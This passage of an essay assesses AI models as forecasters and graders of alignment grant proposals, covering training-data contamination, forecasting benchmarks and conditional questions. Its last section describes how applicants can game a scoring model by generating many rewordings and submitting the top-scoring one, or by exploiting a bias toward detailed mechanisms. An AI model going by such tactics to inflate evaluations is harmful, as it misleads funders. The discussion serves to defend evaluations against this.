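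Chen and colleagues conclude that several models beat top venture capital firms, whose early investments succeeded at 2.9 times the market rate. They acknowledge that the comparison is uncertain because investors can choose only among founders willing to take their money. The data also seem to leave out moderately successful companies, such as one that sold for $100 million, which would count as neither a success nor a failure. This is a problem because the greatest successes are easier to tell from failures than from companies that did fairly well.

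The study's most useful lesson for alignment funders is that *contamination*, the presence of outcomes in a model's training data, can make the model look better at predicting them than it is. The success rate among GPT-4o's picks was 29 percent with less detailed profiles, but 46 percent when Chen and colleagues removed little more than the founders' names. The fuller profiles contained more useful information, but the researchers suspect that the model mostly identified the founders and used training data about what had happened to them. In an early experiment, OpenAI's o3 searched the web and identified a founder in under two minutes from two past jobs, even though the profile hid the employers' names. Even with the final anonymized profiles, a model with web access could identify 15 percent of a sample of successful founders.

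An application from a small field would be even harder to disguise. Suppose a funder tests a model on grant applications from 2023 with all the names removed. An application to study how structure forms in neural networks using singular learning theory would still obviously be from Timaeus, and a recent model's training data may show that Timaeus's founders later helped launch Resolution. The model could then score well on the test without being able to predict how young organizations will do.

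A fair test needs outcomes from after the model's training data ended, and the model must not be able to look them up. The safest approach is to record forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. At about $3 per proposal, a funder could do this for every applicant, including those it rejects, though it would still have to find out what became of the rejected groups.

### From election results to research value

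AI models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems in a competition run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

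Another benchmark, ForecastBench, provides less direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with top human forecasters, whose predictions the institute last collected in 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the models were compared with a frozen baseline rather than with people competing live. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

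The questions in these competitions are very different from a funder's. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the winner of Nepal's elections as an example from the Metaculus Cup. Such questions resolve within months, so forecasters can find out which of their methods work. A funder of alignment research may wait years for an outcome and then have only a rough measure of research value, so a forecaster who consistently overrates mathematical theory or famous founders may never find out.

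Questions about grants are also conditional. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A funder can't replay history, but it could award some grants by lottery and compare their measured effect with the effect an AI model predicted.

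Finally, the value of alignment research depends on how AI develops, which forecasters have often gotten wrong. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. A funder who shared their expectations might have underrated a group whose plan relied on AI to prove difficult theorems. The same progress could make a group less valuable if AI agents can soon do its planned work without it.

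### Applicants who write for the model

Once applicants know that a model will score their proposals, they can tailor them to the model. If a funder uses a public model, an applicant could generate 100 versions of the same plan, score them all and submit the one with the highest score. If the differences in wording cause random, normally distributed variation in the scores, that version will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, even though the proposed research is the same.

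Wen and colleagues checked their model for some weaknesses of this kind. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas barely changed its accuracy. But the model tended to favor ideas with detailed mechanisms for a specific task. It was right in 81 percent of pairs where the winning idea fit that description better, and in 62 percent of the others. An applicant who knew this could add technical detail without improving the idea. None of these tests involved someone repeatedly trying to raise a score, as an applicant for a large grant might.

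Keeping the model secret would help only until applicants guessed which one the funder used. It would be safer to have someone other than the applicant put each plan into a standard format, and to check important claims against independent sources. Claude Code made its mistake about ControlAI by accepting a number that the applicant had a reason to exaggerate. The funder could also have two different models score each proposal and ask a person to investigate when the models disagree, as FutureSearch's forecaster and Claude Code did about GPAI Policy Lab.
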